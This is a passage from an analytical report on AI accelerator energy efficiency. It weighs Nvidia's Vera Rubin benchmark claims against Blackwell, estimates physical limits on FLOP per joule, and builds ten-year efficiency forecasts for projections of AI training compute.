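CoreWeave lists the software techniques it used: 4-bit numbers, separate prefill and decode, experts spread across the rack, and multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. According to Ibarra and colleagues, CoreWeave used all of them on both systems, so their presence can't explain the gain, although a year of tuning could have made them work much better.

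Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with Blackwell results that SemiAnalysis measured in July 2026. They hadn't tested Rubin themselves.

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3x | About 2x |
| 150 | About 10x | Between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | About 6x | About 4x |
| 300 | GB200 can't run this fast | 5.4x |
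| 350 | GB200 can't run this fast | GB300 can't run this fast |

At 150 tokens a second, Rubin's lead over an up-to-date GB300 is probably about 3x. The remaining factor of about 3 in the 10x claim comes from comparing Rubin with an older machine running older software. Software improvements could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since NVIDIA reports that throughput on the same GB300 rack rose by up to 2.7x in six months on a DeepSeek-R1 benchmark, in a test that the cloud company Nebius ran.

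A buyer in 2026 is choosing between Rubin and Blackwell as Blackwell runs now, so Blackwell's current performance is the more useful baseline. Using it also keeps a forecaster from counting the same software progress twice, once in the hardware gain and once as a separate trend. The older baseline does compare the two systems at a similar stage, since Rubin's software is also immature and Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to widen.

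Some of Rubin's new circuits may not have contributed to the gain yet. One mode stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of 8-bit values, or 3.125 bits per weight including the table. NVFP4 uses 1.44 times as many bits, so this mode could speed up decode when reading weights is the bottleneck. Another mode extends 2-of-4 sparsity to activations at run time, with no retraining. CoreWeave's results don't appear to use the sparsity mode, and Nvidia has published no data on how much the mode reduces accuracy.

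### Why the ratio grows with response speed

The lead over GB300 in the table rises from 2x to 5.4x although neither machine changes. A simple model of decode shows how this can happen. Faster responses need shorter steps, but reading the weights takes a fixed time, so less of each step is left for reading users' caches.

Let g be the new system's gain in memory bandwidth. Let x be the required speed as a share of the fastest speed the old system could give a single user. The number of users each system can serve is proportional to the time left after reading the weights, so:

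**throughput gain at equal speed = (g − x) ÷ (1 − x)**

Suppose the old system tops out at 200 tokens a second per user and the new one has 2.4 times the bandwidth:

| Required speed per user | Throughput gain |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 2.6x |
| 100 | 3.8x |
| 150 | 6.6x |
| 180 | 15x |
| 190 | 29x |
| 200 or more | No limit |

The same 2.4x improvement can therefore appear as widely different numbers. The model leaves out prefill, links and memory capacity, and the measured curve is less regular. Rubin's lead over GB300 reaches about 4x near 200 tokens a second, narrows, and then jumps to 5.4x at 300. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the 5.4x to GB300 running at the last, barely viable point of its range.

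Customers who need high speeds get large gains from Rubin, which can serve some speeds that Blackwell can't. But those gains are a poor guide to the energy an average token takes.

### The 30x claim

Nvidia ran the August test itself, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest V4 model. The workload was AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses while the agent uses its tools. Nvidia reported a gain of up to 30x at 160 tokens a second per user, and said at the time that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

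With the formula above, a 2.4x gain in bandwidth becomes 30x if GB300 is running at about 95% of its top speed. This probably explains much of the claimed gain, though Nvidia doesn't break it down. Koparkar credits many techniques, including separate prefill and decode, cache reuse, routing requests to the GPUs that already hold their cache, 4-bit weights and merged GPU programs. Most of these also run on GB300, and Nvidia credits several of them for GB300's own results in its technical post.

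Cache reuse could matter more here than in July. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that caches can supply over 95% of the input in these sessions. A system that runs out of room for its caches has to repeat the prefill. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by Nebius and the storage company WEKA on a server with eight B300 GPUs, also running DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions. Adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, but the result suggests that better cache handling alone can raise output more than a new hardware generation does.

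Nvidia's claim of a 35x lower cost per token is harder to accept than its throughput claim. If Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt and each GPU draws 1.1 to 1.4 times the power, each GPU produces 34 to 42 times as many tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GPU-hour costs 1.5 times as much, which would make tokens 22 to 28 times cheaper. Nvidia may have used a different speed or different prices. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects more broadly that Nvidia's charts of revenue per gigawatt leave out the purchase price and assume that the GPUs are busy all year.

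These ratios also don't multiply across generations. Nvidia claims that GB300 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200 on the same model and benchmark. Multiplying the two claims would make Rubin 450 times as efficient as the H200, but Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is only about nine times the H200's.

### MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, published in November 2026, is a better source because it reports results at many levels of load. MLCommons, an industry group, runs the benchmark, and companies submit their own results. Nvidia's comparison uses Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on coding and business tasks. NVIDIA (2026) gives the details in a footnote:

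| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average speed per user, tokens/s | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for the first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's gain over GB300 is 11x per kilowatt, in line with Nvidia's "over 10x". Both systems had to average at least 50 tokens a second per user, but they didn't have to match on the wait for the first token, which was twice as long on Rubin. GB300 was also serving only one request per GPU, so it had little chance to spread its work over many users.

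By this table, each Rubin GPU draws 2.5 times as much power as each GB300 GPU, far more than the 1.1x to 1.4x estimated earlier. However, the 100.9 kilowatts listed for Rubin is almost exactly the 101 that Nvidia reserves for a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs under its power-management software. If Nvidia divided the output of 32 GPUs by the power of 72, the gain per kilowatt would be about 25x. If the run used all 72, the 11x stands. It is unclear from the footnote which is right. MLCommons had verified only the GB300 result when Nvidia published the comparison.

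Nvidia reports gains of 5x to 10x per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. With equal numbers of requests, it reports 3x to 5x higher speed per user. A 5x speedup per user is more than the 3.5x that the hardware allows per GPU, so software or a different number of GPUs must account for some of it.

Rubin's own results vary even more than the ratios do. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system handling five requests at once produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second but only 32 per user, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

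### Results with less pressure on speed

Rubin's gains are much smaller on other MLPerf tests. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA reports 1,183,327 tokens a second on 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 on 288 GB300s. That is 1.75x the throughput per GPU. For training, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 2x the performance per GPU over GB300.

After adjusting for Rubin's higher power, these results show a gain of about 1.3x to 1.8x in tokens or training work per joule. SemiAnalysis's figure of 2x per megawatt at low speeds is slightly higher. A forecast could therefore use 1.3x to 2x over GB300 for training and bulk inference, and 2x to 4x for services that need 100 to 200 tokens a second per user. All these figures rely on Rubin measurements by Nvidia or a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, so independent tests could change them.

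Better software on older chips could also shrink the lead. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that its optimization system, Maxwell, gave B200s running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash three times the peak throughput they had with vLLM, and beat every comparable published GB300 result. doubleAI is advertising its own product, but AgentX has prompted more than 70 improvements to public serving software, many of which should help Blackwell too.

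### A checklist for vendor claims

The last column shows how much each choice changes the numbers for Rubin.

| Check | What to find out | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Which older system, with software from what date? | About 3x between a 2025 GB200 and a July 2026 GB300, at 150 tokens/s |
| Workload | Which model, how long are the prompts, and how much of the input comes from cache? | 1.75x per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, 11x per kilowatt on agentic Kimi K3 |
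| Latency point | What speed does each user get, how long is the wait for the first token, and is the old system near its limit? | 2x to 5.4x over the same GB300 |
| Format | Do both systems use the same number format, and does the peak speed depend on sparsity? | 5x over GB200 at 4 bits, 3.5x at 8 bits |
| Power boundary | Does the figure cover the chip, the rack or the building, and is it measured or reserved? | 1.35x between the full and reduced reservation for a Rubin rack |
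| Later software | Has the old system become faster since the test? | Up to 2.7x in six months on GB300 |

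## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Vera Rubin's real gain over the previous generation is 1.3x to 4x depending on the workload, which is small compared with the advertised gains. Five or six such gains in a row would still multiply into a large one, so the forecast depends on how long they can continue. Physics sets the outer limit, and the levers determine how close chips will get to it in the next ten years.

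### The physical bound

The most useful estimate of the limit comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. Their model adds up two energies for a single 4-bit operation:

**energy per FLOP = energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance × voltage²**

The left-hand part is the energy of flipping transistors, and the right-hand part is the energy of charging the wires between them. The total wire capacitance is the capacitance per metre times the average wire length times the number of wires. Leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors, was found to be small enough to ignore.

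| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ J) | Thermodynamic minimum, raised so that bits stay reliable |
| Switches per operation | 30–3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and 10% switch at a time; the top allows for control circuits |
| Capacitance per metre | 20–200 picofarads | Today's value is at the top and has barely moved since 2007 |
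| Wire length | 12.5–190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Wires per operation | 30–3,000 | One per switch |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 52 attojoules and the wires take 55, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew the inputs at random many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and largely determines the total.

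Dividing the efficiency estimate by 16 converts it to 16 bits, since the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could plausibly be 40x or 1,000x.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the most speculative input, the middle value in Ho and colleagues' range for switching energy. It puts the switching energy of today's best transistors at 30 to 50 attojoules, 170 to 290 times that value, and the minimum for logic that must not make mistakes at 0.4 attojoules, which is also above it. Using 0.4 attojoules instead would lower the bound by a factor of only about 1.6, but most of the 207x depends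 on transistors getting close to that minimum.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a more pessimistic figure, a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules (1 fJ = 10⁻¹⁵ J) per operation. That floor can't apply to narrow number formats, because a 4-bit multiply-and-add already takes only 10 femtojoules, according to Nvidia's Bill Dally, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026).

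### The gap for a 2026 chip

The H100 dates from 2022, so the 207x is out of date. The table repeats the calculation for newer chips and narrower formats.

| Chip | Power | Gap at 16 bits | Gap at 8 bits | Gap at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 207x | 420x | No 4-bit circuits |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 120x | 235x | 470x |
| Rubin | 1,890 W | Not calculated | 130x | 180x |

Rubin's power figure is its share of the 136 kilowatts that Nvidia reserves for a rack. That share includes power for processors and switches, so the gap for the chip alone is somewhat smaller. Rubin's 4-bit gap is based on Nvidia's headline speed, while the other entries are based on dense speeds.

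The gap is wider at lower precision because the model assumes that each halving of the bits cuts energy fourfold. Dally made the same claim about past halvings in a lecture reported in NUS Newsroom's *The engine behind the AI revolution* (2026). That fairly describes the multipliers, but going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the B200's peak speed at the same rated power.

Forecasters therefore have to match the efficiency cap to the number format in which they count operations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps future efficiency at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is the estimate for 4-bit operations. For training compute counted in 16-bit operations, the equivalent cap is 16 times lower.

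Dally's figure is 10 femtojoules per multiply-and-add. That operation is two FLOP, so the arithmetic takes 5 femtojoules per FLOP, 24 times the bound. Rubin takes about 38 femtojoules per FLOP at its headline speed, 180 times the bound. A factor of about 7.5 in that gap comes from energy used outside the arithmetic, which better design could reduce. Reducing the remaining factor of 24 needs better transistors and wires or lower voltage.

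If chips improve 1.4x a year, the top of the range for the recent trend, they would close the H100's 207x gap in about 16 years and Rubin's 130x gap in about 14. At 1.26x a year, the trend for 32-bit arithmetic, closing Rubin's gap would take 21 years.

### What the bound leaves out

Ho and colleagues counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so the bound excludes off-chip memory and the network. By Dally's figures, fetching the data for one 4-bit multiply-and-add from off-chip memory takes about 10,000 femtojoules, or 1,000 times as much energy as the operation itself.

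If 32 users share each fetch, the fetch still uses about 310 femtojoules per operation, compared with 10 for the arithmetic. Eliminating the arithmetic energy would then improve efficiency by 3%. Even if the chip used each number 5,000 times, as it might in training, the fetch would use 2 femtojoules per operation, and eliminating the arithmetic energy would bring only a 6x gain. The 130x gain is therefore available only if moving data also takes less energy.

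Dally said that most of the energy used to read memory goes to moving the bits to the GPU's pins, and that stacking memory directly on the GPU would give about ten times the bandwidth for the same power. Nvidia is researching this but has no product that uses it yet.

Mamaluy and colleagues start instead from the energy used by whole systems, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, and see room for a further 100x to 10,000x improvement in efficiency. But an H100 at peak speed uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation. Their starting point matches a chip running at 0.7% to 7% of its peak, so part of the improvement they see would come from better utilization.

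### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat released for each bit erased, gives a much higher ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calculates that one joule allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures at room temperature. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10. The resulting limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ FLOP/J of today's chips.

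If efficiency improves 1.4x a year, chips would take 44 years to reach this limit, and they would hit the CMOS bound about 30 years earlier. Real multipliers also flip hundreds of transistors per operation, and to be reliable, each flip needs far more than the minimum energy. Going past the CMOS bound would take a different kind of device, such as analog circuits or reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of releasing it as heat. Forethought's estimate is useful mainly for arguments about the very long run.

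### Published forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Gain | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally, hardware | 10x | None given, 10 years assumed | 1.26x |
| Dally, models | 10x–100x | None given, 10 years assumed | 1.26x–1.58x |
| US Department of Energy target | 100x, then 1,000x | 10 and 20 years | 1.58x and 1.41x |
| *AI+HW 2035*, high confidence | 100x | 5 years | 2.5x |
| *AI+HW 2035*, moderate confidence | 1,000x | 6–10 years | 2.0x–3.2x |
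| Nvidia's aim per generation | 10x–30x | About 2 years | 3.2x–5.5x |

Dally's forecast is from the last slide of his 2024 talk. In it, the hardware gain comes from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and the rest comes from more efficient and more specialised models. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the Department of Energy's target is for microelectronics in general. The last row comes from Ian Buck's talk, which Andy730 transcribed. It refers to Nvidia's advertised throughput for whole systems, so it has the same problems as the 10x and 30x figures for Rubin.

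*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious long-range forecast, a 1,000x gain in efficiency. The roadmap has about 30 contributors from universities and from companies including Nvidia, Google, AMD and OpenAI. The 1,000x is the product of 10x from algorithms and models, 20x from "silicon utilization and advances" and 5x from system-level efficiency.

The 20x is reasonable by itself, at 1.35x a year over ten years, but utilization is counted in the silicon factor and probably in the system factor too. They report that deployed systems often run at 5% to 20% utilization, and they aim for at least 60%, a gain of 3x to 12x. That would account for the whole system factor and leave nothing for utilization to add to the 20x.

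The paper also measures success in "intelligence per joule", which has no agreed unit, and the energy efficiency goal in one of its lists of ten-year goals is only 100x. Because the paper argues for more research funding, its numbers are better read as a target than as a neutral forecast.

Two studies suggest that silicon itself will get harder to improve. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models the next eight manufacturing processes, from 3 nanometres to one called A1.8. (Wentzlaff also co-wrote the accelerator-wall study.) The paper estimates that chips can keep improving at the past rate only if their area grows at least 78-fold over those steps and their manufacturing cost 117-fold. An H100-sized chip would grow to about 64,000 square millimetres, nine-tenths of the area of a standard silicon wafer.

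Stacking layers of silicon would fit more area into the same footprint, but it would multiply the heat per square millimetre. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling can handle only a limited number of layers. Their result concerns the cost of performance and doesn't cap FLOP per joule, but it implies that buyers may stop paying for the old rate of progress well before chips reach the physical bound.

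Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. It projected transistor size and core counts to their physical limits and forecast that GPU speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 already reaches 66 trillion. The model leaves out stacked chips and matrix circuits, so it covers only progress from packing in more transistors.

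### How to combine the levers

Gains that act on different terms of the efficiency identity multiply, as long as the chip's power draw stays the same.

Gains that act on different parts of the same energy bill don't. Amdahl's law applies to them, with shares of energy in place of shares of running time:

**total gain = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + movement share ÷ movement gain)**

If arithmetic takes 30% of the energy in decode and moving data takes 70%, a 3x gain in arithmetic and a 2x gain in data movement together cut energy to 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 of the original, a 2.2x gain. Multiplying the two gains would wrongly give 6x.

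The training cases below count software tuning and larger scale-up domains under utilization, and the decode cases put all cache savings in a single row, to avoid counting a gain twice. Software tuning can be a large part of a measured gain. Dally said in the Singapore lecture that tuning had made the same hardware 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

### Low, middle and high cases for training

The cases cover ten years, starting from a Rubin system at the end of 2026, and measure work per joule on a model of fixed quality.

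| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency at a fixed format | 2.6x | 5.2x | 10x | 10% a year (Dally's figure for manufacturing), 18% (midpoint), 26% (Epoch AI's 32-bit trend) |
| 4-bit training | 1.2x | 1.6x | 2.0x | Fishman and colleagues' measurement over 16 bits, then calculated savings over 8 bits |
| Utilization | 1.0x | 1.4x | 1.8x | Nvidia's fleet average of 20% rising to 35–50% |
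| Optics between racks | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.14x | Estimates for clusters of about 10,000, 40,000 and 400,000 GPUs |
| Cheaper attention | 1.0x | 1.05x | 1.1x | The range for training |
| **Total** | **3.3x** | **13x** | **45x** | |
| **Per year** | **1.13x** | **1.30x** | **1.46x** | |

The gain in the utilization row is smaller than the 1.75x to 2.5x gain in speed because a busier chip draws more power. On the B300, going from one user to sixteen made decode 5.4 times as fast but raised tokens per joule by a factor of only 2.9. Applying the same relationship to training is crude, but better than assuming that power draw stays the same.

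For a developer whose runs already use 4-bit numbers, or already reach 35% of peak speed, the matching row is 1.0x. With both rows at 1.0x, the middle case falls from 13x to about 6x. None of the cases includes any gain from formats below four bits or from faster matrix multiplication.

None of the cases reaches the physical bound. The high case includes a 10x gain in chip efficiency, which is about half of the 130x gap on a logarithmic scale. The chip row is the weakest input because it extends a trend in peak speed per watt through a decade in which Yu and Wentzlaff expect each step to cost far more.

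### The same cases for decode

Decode needs the formula for shared energy bills, with the 30/70 split.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: chip efficiency | 2.6x | 5.2x | 10x | As for training |
| Arithmetic: sparsity | 1.0x | 1.0x | 2.0x | Models pruned to the 2-of-4 pattern |
| Movement: memory hardware | 2x | 3x | 5x | Ma and Patterson's range for processing near memory |
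| Movement: smaller caches | 1.0x | 1.5x | 4.0x | Range for replacing ordinary attention |
| Energy left | 47% | 21% | 5% | The formula above |
| Optics between racks | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.14x | As for training |
| **Total** | **2.3x** | **5.1x** | **23x** | |
| **Per year** | **1.08x** | **1.18x** | **1.37x** | |

Multiplying every row in the high case would give more than 450x, twenty times the right answer.

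The total gain depends mostly on memory hardware. If near-memory designs don't reach the market within ten years, the low case drops to 1.3x and the middle case to 2.1x, however efficient the arithmetic becomes. Doubling the arithmetic gain in the middle case only raises the total from 5.1x to 5.9x.

The cases leave out improvements that let a smaller model match a larger one, such as distillation. Dally's 10x to 100x and Chen and colleagues' 10x are both guesses about the gain from these improvements, and its upper limit can't be measured from the sources of efficiency examined so far. A forecast of useful work per joule has to include this gain explicitly.

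For a fair comparison, the 10x for algorithms has to be removed from *AI+HW 2035*. The roadmap still requires 100x from hardware and systems in at most ten years, which is more than twice the high case for training and four times the high case for decode. Dally's 10x for hardware is close to the middle case for training and between the middle and high cases for decode. The evidence on individual levers supports his forecast better than any other published forecast.

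### Whether AI chip designers change the ceiling

AI systems now do part of the design work on commercial chips. At Nvidia, moving a library of up to 3,000 basic circuit cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. Dally said that a reinforcement-learning program called NVCell now does this work and produces better designs than humans do.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that its first chip, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño made with Broadcom, had gone from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. Roach (2026) reports in *This is how AI should be used* that this is half the typical time. In November, OpenAI said its models had also improved the circuits in Jalapeño's compute blocks and the designs of some general-purpose processor cores, and that it was doing similar work with AMD.

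The evidence is stronger for speed than for efficiency. OpenAI reported that performance per watt in early tests of Jalapeño was "substantially better than current state-of-the-art", and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes efficiency and throughput gains over Blackwell. But Jalapeño is built only for language-model inference, and a specialised chip should beat a general one whoever designs it. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of co-design from that of specialisation.

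Nvidia describes the benefit of AI in chip design mostly as faster iteration. In *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026), the company's Tim Costa says that AI lets engineers explore far more alternatives, and that physics checks remain part of the process and run more often. Dally said in 2026 that being able to ask an AI for a complete new GPU was still a long way off.

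Better design can bring chips closer to the physical bound, but it can't move the bound, because it can't change the energy of a transistor switch or the capacitance of a wire. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs, and an AI that searches more designs could trim that overhead. Ceilings based on human designs, including several in the tables above, could therefore be too low. Closing the 24x gap between today's arithmetic and the bound would still require new devices. AI may help find them, and Mamaluy and colleagues propose searching with machine-learning models instead of slow physical simulations, but any new device would then need years of work in factories.

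Faster design also delivers gains sooner. If design takes half the time between chip generations and AI halves design time, generations arrive in three-quarters of the time. The middle case for training would then reach its 13x gain in 7.5 years instead of ten, or 1.41x a year instead of 1.30x. Manufacturing, packaging and memory supply would limit any further speed-up.

Shorter design cycles also make specialised chips more attractive. If a model architecture stays in demand for 24 months after its developers settle on it, a chip that takes 18 months to design is useful for only six months, while one that takes nine months is useful for 15, or 2.5 times as long. Single-model chips now suit only small, stable models, but the longer period of use could make them worthwhile for larger ones. This is the most plausible way for AI designers to raise decode efficiency above the middle case.

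## Using the forecast in projections of AI compute

People mostly use efficiency forecasts to project how much computing AI developers will be able to do. A projection that starts from electricity multiplies four quantities:

**training FLOP = power × peak FLOP per joule × utilization × time**

One that starts from money swaps the first two:

**training FLOP = hardware spending × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × time**

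Co-design raises peak FLOP per joule, peak FLOP/s per dollar and utilization. It does nothing for the power, money or time available.

Calculating compute from power and calculating it from hardware cost give the same result for any existing system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, xAI's Memphis data centre, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. Its peak speed was 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, or 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplied by the system's power or hardware cost respectively, either figure gives 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 100-day run at 40% utilization.

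The routes give different results only when projected forward, because efficiency per watt and efficiency per dollar grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise 3.5x a year and performance per dollar rises 1.49x. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the 5x annual growth in frontier training compute since 2020.

### One gigawatt for 100 days

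A one-gigawatt site running for 100 days uses 8.64 × 10¹⁵ joules. If its chips deliver 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the run comes to 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times the compute that *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates for xAI's Grok 3. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, wrote that white paper with Epoch AI.

The figure of 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule fits a site full of GB200 racks. Nvidia reserves about 1,740 watts per GPU in those racks, and cooling and power conversion bring the total to roughly 2,000 watts. Each GPU has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives 1.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and 40% utilization reduces that to 5 × 10¹¹. EPRI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–40%. At the 20% that Nvidia found across its large clusters, the same site would get half as many FLOP per joule.

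The table applies the three training cases to this run. It leaves out more efficient attention, which lowers the FLOP a model needs but doesn't increase the FLOP a site can perform.

| Case | Gain by end of 2030 | FLOP in 100 days | Gain by end of 2036 | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6x | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.3x | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Middle | 2.8x | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 13x | 5.4 × 10²⁸ |
| High | 4.4x | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 41x | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |

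The cases start from a Rubin system, which does about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much training work per joule as Blackwell, so every FLOP figure would be higher by that factor for a site built with Rubin racks. The high and low cases differ by less than 3x in 2030 but by about 13x in 2036, so assumptions about power and money matter more than the choice of case in a forecast that stops in 2030.

### What published forecasts assume about efficiency

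Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. It assumes that by 2030 chips will be 4x more efficient, 8-bit training will double efficiency again, and training runs will last three times as long. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 6 gigawatts and have to deliver about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. By the end of 2030, this report's middle case reaches 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule starting from GB200, or 1.8 to 2.5 × 10¹² starting from Rubin, so Epoch's forecast still looks reasonable.

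EPRI assumes that efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of the 26% and 40% trends for chips. The upper figure adds a doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years (1.33 × 2^(1/5) = 1.52). EPRI acknowledges that the full doubling may not happen. If 8-bit training brought only the 1.2x gain that Fishman and colleagues measured for 4-bit training, spread over the same five years, the upper figure would fall to 38%.

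Pilz and colleagues measured the efficiency of the 57 AI supercomputers that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened between 2019 and March 2025. They divided each one's peak 16-bit speed by the power its whole site needed. Performance per watt improved 1.34x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25x to 1.43x. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because cooling and power conversion were already close to their efficiency limits.

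This is useful evidence about the rate of improvement without one-time gains. The comparison stays at 16 bits, and the V100, which dominated the early systems, already had matrix instructions, so Dally's two largest sources of gain contribute little to the 1.34x. But the figure describes peak speed, not delivered speed, and part of it simply repeats the chip trend, because where owners didn't report a site's power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the chips' rated power and a fixed allowance for everything else.

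Rubin's dense 8-bit speed per watt is 2.5 to 3.2 times that of the GB200, which came out about two years earlier, or a gain of 1.6x to 1.8x a year. Training work per joule rose only 1.3x to 1.8x, or 1.14x to 1.34x a year. A forecaster who extrapolated peak efficiency and held utilization at 40% would therefore have overestimated Rubin's gain in training efficiency.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25x a year to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Chip production contributes a factor of 1.65 a year, and chip efficiency, meaning speed per unit of silicon area, contributes a factor of 1.35. Power per H100-equivalent improves more slowly in Dean's figures, by about 1.22x a year from 2024 to 2027.

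In Dean's forecast, the leading company has 40 times as much compute at the end of 2027 as it had three years earlier, and can run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. The superintelligence claim depends on the scenario's rapid progress in AI research. Chip efficiency contributes only a factor of about 2.5 to the 40x increase. If chip efficiency grew 1.13x a year instead, the company would have 1.7 times less compute, a delay of about five months at its projected growth rate.

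Forecasts of other inputs have been further off. Dean projected that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of that year. The estimates may differ partly because they include different things.

| Forecast | Efficiency gain per year | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.28x, plus 2x once for 8-bit training | Runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, at about 6 GW |
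| EPRI | 1.33x–1.52x | Largest run draws 4–16 GW by 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.34x, measured | Leading supercomputer needs 9 GW in June 2030 |
| Dean | 1.35x per area, about 1.22x per watt | World AI compute grows 10x by the end of 2027 |
| Low, middle and high cases | 1.13x, 1.30x, 1.46x | See the table above |

The five estimates around 1.33x to 1.35x are closer to one estimate than to five independent ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Dean took 1.35x from Epoch AI, Epoch AI worked on EPRI's paper, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has four authors, three of them affiliated with Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's forecast.

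More recent projections imply similar rates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models in 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as those in 2025, while power for frontier AI grows 2.1x a year. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that power at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing 2.5x to 3x a year and their compute about 4x, which implies efficiency gains of 1.3x to 1.6x a year.

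A rate of 1.35x a year is reasonable up to 2030 but shouldn't be extended for decades. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects to 2050, partly from trends in chip production and efficiency, and concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. From 2026 to 2050, 1.35x a year would compound to about 1,300x, ten times the estimated 130x gap between Rubin and the physical bound at 8 bits, so any projection that long needs a ceiling on efficiency.

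### Counting one gain twice

Many forecasts multiply physical compute by algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of quality. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic progress is 3x a year for language models. Multiplying the two is valid only if no gain is counted in both.

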